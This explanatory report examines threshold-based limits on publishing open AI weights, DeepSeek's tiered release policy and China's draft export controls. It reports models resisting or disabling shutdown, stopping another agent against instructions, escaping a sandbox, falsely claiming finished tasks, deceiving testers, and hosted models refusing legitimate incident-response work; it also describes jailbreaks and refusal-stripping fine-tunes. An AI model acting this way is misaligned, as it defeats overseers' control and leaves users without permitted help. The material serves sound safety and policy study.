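# Restricting open-weight AI releases only above a threshold

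## Why a release pledge might bind only the strongest models

The weights of an AI model are the numbers, billions of them in a large model, that training adjusts until the model responds usefully to its inputs. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers and may sell access through an app or a programming interface. If the developer posts the weights online instead, the model is open-weight, and anyone can download it, run it on their own machines, modify it and pass it on. People often call these models "open source", but Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026) point out in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that most of these releases leave out the training code and data, so outsiders can use and change the model but can't rebuild it.

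Some companies, governments and researchers have proposed or adopted rules that restrict publishing a model's weights only if its capabilities exceed a set level, called the release threshold. These rules appeal partly because developers behind the frontier (the most capable models at a given time, open or closed) can accept them without giving up much. Mistral, a French company, or one of the smaller Chinese laboratories could promise to withhold any model stronger than it can currently build and still publish its next model as planned. Whether such a promise is worthwhile depends on the effects of publishing weights and on how developers react to each other.

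### Releases go one way

A developer can release a closed model's weights later, but it cannot recall them once they are public. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as one of the defining features of the problem. Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the open-weight GLM models, produced the framework jointly.

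The first reason is that copies of a released model can remain after the original is deleted. Hugging Face, the main public library of open models, can delete a file, which stops many casual users, but it can't remove copies on private drives or other sites. The image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 turned out, after its release, to be capable of producing child sexual abuse material. It was eventually taken down, but according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, it still circulates widely.

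Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone who holds the weights can train the model a little further (fine-tuning) until it stops refusing. Tse and colleagues cite research in which a small number of harmful examples was enough, and other research in which the model, when prompted, wrote those examples itself. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the search term "abliteration", a popular technique for stripping out refusals. That number shows how available such models are but is little evidence of danger, since an uncensored weak model is still weak. Still, most users don't need the skill to remove safeguards themselves, because they can download a model that a competent team has already modified and posted.

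The sturdiest defence is to filter hazardous material out of the training data, which leaves later fine-tuning much less to bring back. Bengio and colleagues put the advantage over defences added after training at a factor of ten, though filtering may also weaken some useful abilities. Filtering does not help when users supply the dangerous information themselves, for instance by connecting the model to a document library.

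Once the weights are released, the developer also can no longer see what people do with the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what the host of a closed model can do: monitor usage, limit how fast anyone queries the model, detect odd activity, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse, or switch the model off. The developer can do none of this for a downloaded copy. Attackers do get round the safeguards of closed models, but the host can at least notice and respond. When Anthropic, the maker of the closed Claude models, found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, it banned and reported the accounts, whereas the developer of an open-weight model would probably never have known about such use.

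### What open weights are good for

Open-weight releases have large benefits, most of which a closed model cannot provide. Without these benefits, the sensible rule would be to release no weights.

The obvious reason is cost. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who downloads one pays only for the computing to run it. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 estimates of what one long simulated cyberattack exercise would cost at advertised prices: roughly $85 on Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and 4.6, $46 on GLM-5.2 and $1.19 on DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Advertised prices are a rough guide, because the institute did not run the open models through their makers' own services. Cheap access also lets others build on open models. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*,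 Rakuten AI 3.0, launched as Japan's largest model and partly funded by the Japanese government, turned out to be based on DeepSeek V3, and Singapore's flagship Sea-Lion on Alibaba's Qwen. The largest open models are a partial exception. Moonshot, the Chinese developer of the 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3, recommends at least 64 accelerator chips to run it, which puts it out of reach of a small hospital whatever the licence allows.

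Control over a model matters most when something goes wrong. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company's response team tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker. The commercial models it tried first refused, because the evidence contained real attack commands and their safeguards treated it as an attack. The team completed the analysis with GLM 5.2, an open model, on its own infrastructure, which also kept sensitive evidence in-house. This is one example of an open model helping a defender after closed models refused, but Commey cautions that nobody ran a matched comparison and nobody knows how often hosted models refuse such work.

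Researchers gain too, because some work on how models function internally needs the parameters, which no programming interface provides. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) credits DeepSeek's R1 with making independent safety research on near-frontier models possible. Open models also compete with closed ones. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that their shares of use on one marketplace shift with their relative price and capability, as one would expect if customers treat them as substitutes.

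Most benefits of open weights do not require the strongest models. Someone adapting a model to a minority language or to medical notes can use a weaker one. A rule that restricts only the strongest models would mainly hurt users such as security teams, which may need those models to defend against attackers with frontier tools.

### The free-rider problem

If the leading developers withhold their next models because they consider them too dangerous to publish, each loses users, while everyone benefits from the added safety, including competitors who publish anyway. This is a free-rider problem, in which each developer would like the others to hold back. It is worse for model weights than for pollution, because the air gets much cleaner when nine factories out of ten cut their emissions, but a single developer can make a dangerous model available to the whole world even if nine others withhold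 comparable ones.

Commey puts this argument in mathematical form. Suppose that a group shut out of a withheld model finds an adequate substitute at a rate λ per year, whether by building one, stealing one or downloading a rival's. The chance that it still has none after *t* years is e<sup>−λt</sup>, and publication would add that chance multiplied by the model's usefulness to the group. In his baseline, which uses invented rates, λ is 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for ordinary defenders. After one year about 39% of the adversaries would still lack a substitute, against about 50% of the defenders, so withholding would deny the capability to a larger share of defenders than of adversaries. Casual attackers have no means of finding a substitute, so their λ is close to zero, and withholding works almost completely against them until somebody else publishes a comparable model, which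 raises λ sharply for everyone. The real rates have not been measured, so the formula cannot be used to decide whether to publish, but it does show that the value of one developer's restraint depends heavily on what the others release.

Commey judges that DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 shortened whatever advantage American developers could get from withholding models on their own. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that Anthropic flagged its Opus 4 as potentially high-risk for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, while an updated R1, free to download, beat Opus 4 on aggregate benchmarks. They concede that general benchmarks are not weapons tests. The comparison is also limited because Anthropic's models are closed in any case, so the company gave up no planned release.

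A company that sells access to its models already has commercial reasons to keep its weights private, such as subscription revenue, usage data, and customers who cannot easily leave. A developer whose business depends on publishing its weights would give up real benefits by withholding them. *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition of the review by Bengio and colleagues, describes these benefits, which include having its tools become industry standards, incorporating outsiders' improvements for free, and recruiting from the community around its models. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) identifies geopolitical rivalry as another pressure against holding back alone.

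Developers can also make free-riding sound respectable by appealing to marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools. Once one dangerous model is public, the marginal risk of a second is small, and each developer can truthfully say so. Transformer fears that American companies will reason, "why not release another?" But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk can add up to a substantial one over successive releases.

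### Restricting only the top

A tiered pledge restricts releases only above a threshold, so it preserves the benefits of ordinary open models, and a developer whose models fall below the threshold gives up nothing today by signing. People who disagree about much else support versions of this idea. Tse and colleagues confine their framework to models near the frontier and recommend lighter measures for releases well below it. Özcan and colleagues want openness in proportion to demonstrated safety. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good", and welcomed proposals to test the most capable models, open and closed, while exempting weaker ones.

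A pledge that requires no sacrifice today also changes nothing today. It matters only once a developer that has signed it builds a model above the threshold and must give up releasing the weights openly. The most important signature is that of the developer about to publish the strongest open-weight model, which also has the most to lose by signing. Developers that have not signed can still publish models at any level.

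Much therefore depends on how the pledge sets its threshold. A fixed threshold stays at a stated level even when other models improve. A relative threshold is set by comparison with another model, such as the strongest open-weight model, and moves when a new one surpasses it. The threshold also needs a measure, which could be compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training, or capability, meaning what the model can do in tests in areas such as cyberattack or biology.

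A threshold can be fixed or relative, and either kind can measure compute or capability. The European Union's AI Act uses a fixed compute threshold, placing extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) studies a relative compute threshold, which covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run to date. Its median forecast is that this threshold will capture 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, while the number of models above the EU's threshold will grow from about 30 in April 2025 to 165 by the end of 2028. A fixed capability threshold would block the release of any model that crosses a stated danger line, such as the "red lines" for cyber offence and biological threats that Tse and colleagues adopt. DeepSeek's policy of December 2026 uses a relative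 capability threshold. It lets the company publish any model weaker than the strongest open-weight one, according to *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件*, a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家.

A developer knows a model's training compute before the model is finished and can count it without running any dangerous tests. But compute is a poor guide to danger, and it is getting worse because distillation, which trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets developers get more capability from the same chips. Capability tests come closer to measuring what people worry about, but they are harder to do well. Tests of an open-weight model have to cover what a skilled user could get the model to do after removing its safeguards, so Tse and colleagues would set the danger threshold lower for open models than for closed ones. They also note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests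 from real use, which makes reassuring results harder to trust.

### Policy, pledge and law

The real cases involve a mix of company policies, pledges among developers, and laws. A company's managers can rewrite its policy. A pledge gives each developer some reason to expect restraint from the others, which is needed to address the free-rider problem, but it binds only signatories and usually depends on reputation. A law binds every developer in a government's jurisdiction, whether or not they agreed to it, and can carry penalties.

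In September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) reports that the accord has no penalties or means of enforcement. In November ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that it contains no shared risk limits and that Google and Meta did not sign. As reported, neither document sets a release threshold, and no Chinese developer signed either one.

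Laws also have gaps. Kumar and Manning observe that neither the EU nor the United States would apply its compute rules to a model trained and offered only in, say, China. This limit weakens the rules for open-weight models, because weights posted in one country are available in all of them. Amodei concludes that the testing he proposes would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to take part.

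Two questions apply to any rule of this kind, whatever its legal form. The first is whom it binds, and in particular whether it binds the developer whose next release would be the strongest open-weight model in the world. The second is what moves the threshold. A government or company may move it deliberately because tests have shown a new danger or defences have improved. It may also drift, meaning that the threshold or the set of models it covers changes without anyone deciding on safety grounds that it should. For example, a relative threshold rises when a competitor publishes a stronger model, and a fixed compute threshold starts to cover developers who were once below it as training runs grow.

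## DeepSeek's three release tiers, December 2026

On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek posted its *Summary of the DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy* (title translated) in its website's transparency centre. The document lists what the company must do before publishing a new model's weights. The conditions are stricter for models that are stronger relative to those already available.

DeepSeek's earlier promises were much looser. In December 2024 it and sixteen other Chinese companies signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments. According to Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, the signatories agreed to attack their own models in search of severe threats, to be open about what the models can do, and to set up internal structures for security. A company could do all of this and still publish a model that failed every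 test. Chang and Hsiao, in *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, relay a newspaper report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek completed an evaluation of its models' most serious risks but kept the results private.

According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*, DeepSeek remains committed to open weights under its new policy because they help research and economic innovation, make AI more transparent and strengthen society's defences. The company wants to manage the risks while keeping those benefits.

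### Four risk areas, three tiers

The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Harmful manipulation means using AI to persuade or deceive people on a large scale. Loss of control means people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model.

DeepSeek assesses releasing a model's weights separately from offering the model through its website or programming interface. When it hosts a model, it can run guardrails on its servers, such as filters that block dangerous requests, but these do not come with the downloaded weights. A model might therefore be acceptable as a hosted service but not as a download. Withholding the weights is also less costly because DeepSeek could still sell access to the model.

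DeepSeek tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, and how well the protections work, according to the news site ifeng Tech. In each risk area, it then compares the model with reference models and assigns one of three tiers. The table combines accounts from IT之家 and Yicai Global.

| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The model passes the ordinary safety assessment |
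| L2 | Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | Red-line analysis, strict protective measures, testing without guardrails and committee approval; DeepSeek also considers a staged release |
| L3 | Equal to or above the frontier | Red-line analysis that shows a sufficient safety margin, a written internal record of that margin, and committee approval |

A model can be L3 for cyberattacks and L1 for chemical and biological risks. Nobody can publish only the harmless part of a set of weights, so the strictest tier has to determine how the whole model is released if the separate ratings are to have any effect.

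In a red-line analysis, DeepSeek estimates the risk that remains after its protective measures and compares it with a level it treats as unacceptable. The safety margin is the distance between the two. L3 therefore allows DeepSeek to publish the weights of even the strongest model in the world if it concludes that the margin is wide enough. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it can pause the release, substitute another version or remove the dangerous capability, ifeng Tech reports.

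The accounts differ on which models DeepSeek must test without guardrails. IT之家 lists such testing as a condition for L2, while Yicai's longer Chinese report says it applies to every model DeepSeek intends to publish. The second version would be more protective, because people who download an L1 model don't get the server's filters either.

Even this test may not be strict enough, because it leaves in place the refusals that DeepSeek trained into the model. A stricter test would be to fine-tune the model to stop refusing and then measure what it can do, as OpenAI did with its open model gpt-oss.

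### Who judges the judges

DeepSeek has set up an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which must approve the release of any weights in L2 or L3. It has at least seven members, including a chair and two vice chairs, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. The committee can invite outside experts when necessary, but as Yicai Global describes it, no outsider has a permanent seat.

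Some committee members will have spent months building the model under review or will be responsible for its commercial success. Others, from security and legal, have more reason to be careful. The mix is sensible for an internal body, but the committee both carries out the policy and supervises it, so no separate group in the company checks whether it applied the rules properly. Outsiders can't check either while the record of the safety margin stays internal.

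The committee has to choose the benchmarks for each risk area, and different open-weight models may score highest on different benchmarks. The result also depends on how hard the testers work to bring out each model's abilities. If a company tests its own model quickly and a rival's thoroughly, its own model could end up in L1 even if nobody cheats.

Comparing a model with the frontier is harder still. DeepSeek can download a rival's open-weight model and test it the same way as its own, but it can reach a closed model only through the owner's service, where safeguards block many of the relevant requests. The closed model may then score below its real ability in cyberattack or biology. That would lead DeepSeek to place its own models in L3 too early, which errs on the side of caution. If DeepSeek instead relies on scores that closed developers publish, it has to trust its competitors' testing.

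In its Chinese report, Yicai questions whether companies will strictly enforce their safety commitments when these conflict with commercial interests. DeepSeek has not yet publicly faced such a conflict under its policy. The obvious test would be an L3 model that users are waiting for but the committee declines to publish.

Li Xiaojian, chief executive of the Chinese safety company Fangcun AI, argues in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that open-weight models give independent researchers more to examine than closed ones. Outsiders could compare a published DeepSeek model with its predecessors and work out whether the company had put it in the right tier. But they would find a mistake only after the weights were out, too late to correct it.

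### What outsiders found in DeepSeek's models

Outside tests of DeepSeek's existing models give some idea of what the committee will have to weigh. In the spring of 2026, FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, examined V4 Pro, DeepSeek's most advanced model. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) report that the model refused every dangerous request they made directly about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. But three kinds of attack that require little skill succeeded in 98% to 100% of cases in every area.

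One of the attacks was a jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model to ignore its safety training. Somebody had shared it on social media for the previous model, V3.2, and it worked unchanged on V4 Pro. The jailbroken model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding.

These numbers measure how often V4 Pro gave forbidden help, not how much that help would contribute to a real attack. A model can answer every question about weapons and still leave a novice unable to build one. But Struppek and colleagues do establish that the refusals offered almost no protection, even through DeepSeek's own programming interface. When the committee estimates the remaining risk of an open release, it should therefore assume that the model's refusals offer very little protection and that attackers get close to its full capability.

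Concordia AI, the safety organisation that wrote a risk framework with Z.AI, published an evaluation of V4 Pro at the end of November, days before the policy appeared. DeepSeek commissioned the work and promised not to review, change or veto the conclusions. The evaluation covered five risk categories, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. According to Hoje Macau's *Modelo da DeepSeek ultrapassou tentativas de desactivação* (2026), Concordia found large safety improvements between the April and August versions. It judged that the model had a "limited capacity" to copy itself or deceive its creators, but the model resisted attempts to shut it down in some cases.

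With this improvement, the August version may do better on FAR.AI's tests, which Struppek and colleagues published in May. But Concordia also warned that the gains depend on safeguards that malicious users with enough technical skill can get around. That would be a serious weakness even in a hosted model, and in an open-weight model it means the gains protect mainly against people who make little effort to bypass the safeguards.

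DeepSeek's promise not to interfere makes the Concordia evaluation more credible than an internal one, but the company chose the evaluator and can decide not to commission another. The reported conditions for the three tiers don't include an outside evaluation. Concordia published its findings about three months after DeepSeek released the August version, too late to affect that release.

Fangcun AI ran 34 evaluations of a newer model, V4.1 Flash-1017, without funding, free computing or private access from DeepSeek. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* reports that the model did better than earlier V4 systems in several of them. The model disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests when Fangcun warned it that a shutdown was imminent, and in 2% when Fangcun explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. In another test, it stopped a second agent's program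 to free up memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

The gap between 39% and 2% suggests that the model mostly followed a clear instruction but prioritised finishing its task without one. Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to know it was being tested, so its behaviour in normal use might differ. The same problem affects the behavioural tests in DeepSeek's own policy.

These results also show a limit of the tiers, which rank models by capability. DeepSeek says that risk also depends on a model's tendencies, and that a model able to deceive people differs from one that is also inclined to. A model could be weaker than the strongest open-weight model in all four areas, and so belong in L1, but have a stronger tendency to resist shutdown. The ordinary safety assessment would have to catch that, because L1 models don't go to the committee.

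### How a rival's release changes DeepSeek's duties

DeepSeek compares its models with the strongest open-weight model on the reasoning that a weaker one carries little marginal risk. This reasoning is strongest when the two models cost about the same to run, but prices differ widely. In its simulated cyberattack exercise, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that V4 Pro cost a small fraction of what GLM-5.2 did. A model slightly weaker than the open-weight leader can still make attacks far cheaper, but ranking by capability alone would put it in L1.

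The bigger difficulty is that each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose the strongest open-weight model scores 60 on a test of cyberattack skills and the best closed model scores 80 (these numbers are invented). DeepSeek finishes a model that scores 65, which puts it in L2. The committee studies the red lines, approves the release, and DeepSeek publishes the weights. The strongest open-weight model now scores 65, so DeepSeek's next model, at 64, is L1 and needs only the ordinary safety assessment, although it would have needed the full L2 review before the 65-scoring model was released.

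If other developers adopted the same rule, their L1 limit would rise too, and they could all publish models scoring up to 65 without examining the red lines themselves. They would be relying on the DeepSeek committee's judgment of a different model. Any one company's approval would raise the limit for all of them, so the most lenient committee would effectively set it.

Suppose DeepSeek has an unpublished model at 70, which is in L2, and Moonshot, a rival that follows no such rule, publishes one at 75. DeepSeek's model drops to L1 and no longer needs the committee's approval or the red-line analysis, although the model itself has not changed. Under DeepSeek's rule, only the strength of the published model matters, not whether Moonshot tested it or how well.

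Releases of closed models can also relax the rule. If a closed developer launches a model that scores 90, a DeepSeek model that scores 82 moves from L3 to L2, even though nobody can download the closed model's weights. Marginal risk is a weaker justification for this change, because the closed model's owner can still cut attackers off.

For a model of a given strength, other developers' releases can relax DeepSeek's conditions but hardly ever tighten them, because nobody can recall published weights and so the strongest open-weight model doesn't get weaker. A developer with a model in L2 also has a reason to wait. If a rival publishes something stronger first, the rival takes the risk and the criticism, and the developer that waited can skip the review.

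The rule rightly puts the heaviest review on models that raise the open-weight record, because they add the most to what attackers can download. DeepSeek must take such a model to its committee. But this review applies only to DeepSeek's own record-breaking models, so when another company holds the record in all four areas, DeepSeek can publish anything weaker under L1.

The committee reviews models in L2, the band between L1 and L3. This band narrows as open-weight models catch up with the closed frontier, leaving the committee fewer models to review. If an open-weight model matched the frontier, L2 would disappear. A model just below the frontier would then need only the ordinary assessment, while one that matched it would need a documented safety margin.

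DeepSeek could keep its red line at the same level of danger whatever other developers publish, but it has to do the red-line analysis only from L2 upwards, and the threshold for L2 rises as other developers release stronger models. If a rival published a model past DeepSeek's red line, DeepSeek could release its own model past that line as L1, without a red-line analysis, provided that it was a little weaker than the rival's and passed the ordinary assessment.

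Supporters of the rule can answer that DeepSeek's restraint would achieve little by then. That is a fair point about any single release, but a weaker one about a series, because small increases in risk can add up. The pace of releases would determine how quickly such a limit rises in practice, and a pledge could hold it in place by other means.

### What the other Chinese labs have disclosed

Rivals can change DeepSeek's obligations, so it matters whether they have similar rules. Mint's *As US giants OpenAI and Anthropic warn about risks*, published at the end of September 2026, describes the safety measures of several Chinese developers. Alibaba's governance principles for its Qwen models include reliability, safety, privacy protection and human oversight. Tencent's safety framework covers data, algorithms and operations. In Mint's description, neither company names a capability level at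 which it would keep a model's weights private.

DeepSeek's disclosures looked much the same at that point. The company said it assessed and attacked its models throughout development and trained them on safety data. It also advised people who use its models as agents to limit the agents' permissions and require human approval for important actions. The December policy is more specific than anything Mint attributes to the other companies, because it ties a decision about the weights to the result of a comparison.

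Moonshot's main recent disclosure came after researchers got its Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons. The company began a review, which can improve its next model but not the copies already in circulation.

Moonshot also matters because its models are strong. In August its Kimi K3 bypassed a sandbox, a closed environment for running risky software, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing it there, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. The incident suggests that K3 is a serious candidate for the reference model in cyberattacks, though it does not show how K3 would compare with other open-weight models on DeepSeek's tests. If K3 is the reference model, Moonshot's decision to publish it helped determine how much DeepSeek may release without going to its own committee.

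More of these companies are letting outsiders test their models. Hoje Macau reports that Tencent and Zhipu (also called Z.AI) recently brought in external evaluators. These tests give the public and other developers some evidence of how dangerous the models are, but evaluators can only report what they find, and the developer still decides whether to publish.

The problems such evaluators find are probably widespread. Mint mentions controlled experiments in which models from Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek falsely claimed to have finished tasks, tried to get around restrictions or deceived people. Li told Global Times that Fangcun's results pointed to problems common to large AI models rather than specific to DeepSeek. If he is right, DeepSeek differs from its Chinese competitors mainly in having written down when it would withhold a model.

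That commitment covers only DeepSeek's models. DeepSeek can't require Moonshot or Alibaba to review a release, and its own rule gives it more freedom when they release models without a review. A common limit would need an agreement among the developers or action by the Chinese government. According to The Standard, the government relies on developers' legal duties, state-backed standards and outside testing, and has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies.

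## China's government and limits on its strongest open models

The Chinese government could limit every developer in the country, but so far it has allowed them to release their strongest models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, notes that officials could stop a release by law or by less formal means, and concludes that they did not see DeepSeek's V4, Z.ai's GLM 5.2 or Moonshot's Kimi K3 as an unacceptable risk. In the second half of 2026, however, the government began creating ways to limit releases, and observers disagree about whether it intends to use them.

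### Why the government encouraged open weights

Chinese developers have far less computing power than American ones. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to an analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute (Cheung and Wang, 2026, *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*). Publishing weights partly makes up for this, because developers elsewhere improve the models at their own expense and Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to them.

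Open models also help the government abroad. Twenty-nine countries became founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai in July 2026. The organization offers developing countries access to models. At home, a ministry, bank or army that holds the weights can run a model offline on secret data, and no supplier can cut off its access.

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that China can also tolerate these releases because few people have the hardware to run its largest models on a scale that would threaten the country. The engineer added that the United States, which has the hardware, already has stronger models. This is a marginal-risk argument, but it covers only the risk to China. It also leaves out hosting companies, which run open models for customers who lack the hardware.

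Some Chinese legal scholars want limits on open releases. At a roundtable that the Supreme People's Court's intellectual property court convened in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file it with the regulator, while frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Core technology bearing on national security would in principle stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would bar the release of any weights that could help someone make components of chemical or biological weapons or find weaknesses in computer systems. Huang's proposal sets a fixed capability threshold, while Chen's tiers depend on a technology's strategic importance.

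### A private meeting and a public speech

In early July 2026 Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had called in Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss curbing foreign access to their most advanced models. *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security, notes that the options went as far as barring public release. Cheung and Wang add that officials raised the idea of treating leaks or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law.

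On 17 July, President Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing." Many commentators took this as a promise to keep Chinese models open. But Xi also called for legal controls, monitoring and emergency systems, and better safeguards against losing control of AI. Webster connects this pairing to a formula Xi has used since 2014, that development and security depend on each other.

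Xi's phrase about openness is also broader than its English translation suggests. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's *The Strategist*, traces it to a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models. Officials and state media have since applied it to data sets, cloud computing and chip designs. Xi could therefore keep his promise through other kinds of sharing while developers withheld their best models.

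Moonshot still uploaded the full weights of Kimi K3 ten days after the speech. Alibaba, which had kept the weights of its latest Qwen model private, announced two days after the speech that it would publish the next version.

### The October draft

On 16 October 2026, in Announcement No. 48, the Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue of those that China bans or restricts from export. Of these, 23 concern AI and the rest biomedicine and solar power. The public had until 15 November to comment. Two days later, *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm JT&N, still described the new entries as under consultation. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), a legal briefing dated 20 November, also treats them as proposals.

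One part took effect immediately. Until the final catalogue replaces the draft, exporters must register transfers of the listed technologies with the Commerce Ministry in advance. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) finds no precedent for this requirement in earlier revisions and suggests that officials want better data before deciding what to license.

Under the draft, a company would need a licence to export the core technology of a large model, including its weights, source code and architecture, if the model met any one of these tests:

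| Test | Level | Chinese models in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | At least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP | None released; the largest used about 2×10<sup>25</sup> |
| Size | At least 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0 and two Qwen 3.8 models |
| World-leading capability | Global top ten at the time of export | Depends on the ranking |

The draft therefore combines fixed thresholds for compute and size with a relative threshold. The compute and size counts come from estimates by the research group Epoch AI, which ChinaTalk cites.

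The compute threshold is ten times the one in the EU's AI Act, and the largest Chinese training runs would have to grow fivefold to reach it. The parameter threshold would affect Chinese developers sooner. DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Z.ai all have models near or above one trillion parameters, and Alibaba has announced plans for models of 5 to 10 trillion, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026).

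Many Chinese models use only a small part of their network for each task, which saves compute, so a FLOP count understates their capability. A parameter count doesn't have this problem, but developers choose the number of parameters. A company could avoid the test by stopping at 1.9 trillion, with a model that is just as capable.

The top-ten test is the least predictable. It uses evaluations by unnamed "mainstream" testing organisations and large industrial platforms, and leaderboards often disagree. The rankings can measure overall performance, specialised abilities, training efficiency, number of calls from users, or safety. A popular but fairly weak model might need a licence, and so might a model that ranks among the ten safest in the world. Neither result would make sense if the only aim were to stop dangerous models from spreading.

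The ranking also applies at the time of export, so a model can drop out of the top ten when competitors release better ones. The Commerce Ministry has separately promised to remove technologies from the catalogue once they are no longer advanced. Both policies make sense for protecting a commercial lead, but a model that is no longer among the most advanced can still help an attacker.

### Where the draft does address danger

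The draft also covers dangerous uses, mainly in cybersecurity. It would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code at a specified level of ability and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. According to Colville in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, the criteria include high success rates at running such code, evading defences, escaping sandboxes and self-replication. Exporters would need a licence for AI whose ability to find software vulnerabilities exceeds a set level.

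These are capability thresholds of the kind a safety pledge might use. The Ministry does not say in its published answers whether the ban covers only specialised attack tools or also general-purpose models that can do the same things. JT&N advises companies to check a product's technical scores, actual functions and intended purpose rather than rely on its label. If the ban covers general-purpose models, this entry could matter more than the parameter threshold, since the strongest of those models are becoming skilled at cyberattacks.

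Akin's list of the AI entries includes no test for whether a model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The biomedicine section would ban exports of techniques for making pathogens more dangerous, but that is separate from restricting a model that explains them. DeepSeek's policy, by contrast, is to rate every model separately for chemical and biological risk.

Training data can also trigger the controls, however weak the model is. The draft would ban exports of models that developers trained on the state's "core data" and then offered as a service, and would require a licence for those trained on the less sensitive "important data". JT&N points out that this could cover weights even if the data never left China. A company would not need a licence if important data makes up no more than 0.1% of the training data and the company meets several safeguards, or if the important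 data is legally public.

### Whether publishing weights is an export

IT之家's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026) reproduces the Commerce Ministry's answers in full. The Ministry considers restricted technology exported when it moves from inside China to outside it. It never states that publishing weights counts, but it implies this by including open-sourcing among the exports that would receive an automatic licence. With this licence, companies could essentially go ahead as soon as they reported the release.

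The route by which a restricted model reaches foreign users would determine what its developer has to do:

| Route | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Programming interface, app, website, hosted software or lightweight version on a device | Not a technology export |
| Publishing new weights | Automatic licence |
| Installing the model on the company's own cloud abroad | Controlled, but may get an automatic licence |
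| Installing it elsewhere abroad | Controlled, with an ordinary licence |
| Weights already in the public domain | Outside the controls |

Models below all the thresholds would stay free, and the Ministry expects this to cover the great majority of AI technology.

A company could therefore give its weights to the whole world more easily than it could install them for a single foreign customer. That is hard to explain as a safety measure, but it makes more sense if the government wants to protect its companies' trade secrets while keeping the benefits of open models, which come partly from reaching as many developers as possible.

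Akin notes that the exemption for public technology covers every AI entry, including the banned ones, but that automatic licences are available only for the restricted ones. A company therefore could not lawfully publish a banned model for the first time. If it did so anyway, the controls would stop applying because the model would be public, though the company might still be punished for the release. ChinaTalk sees an incentive for companies to publish large models before the rules become final.

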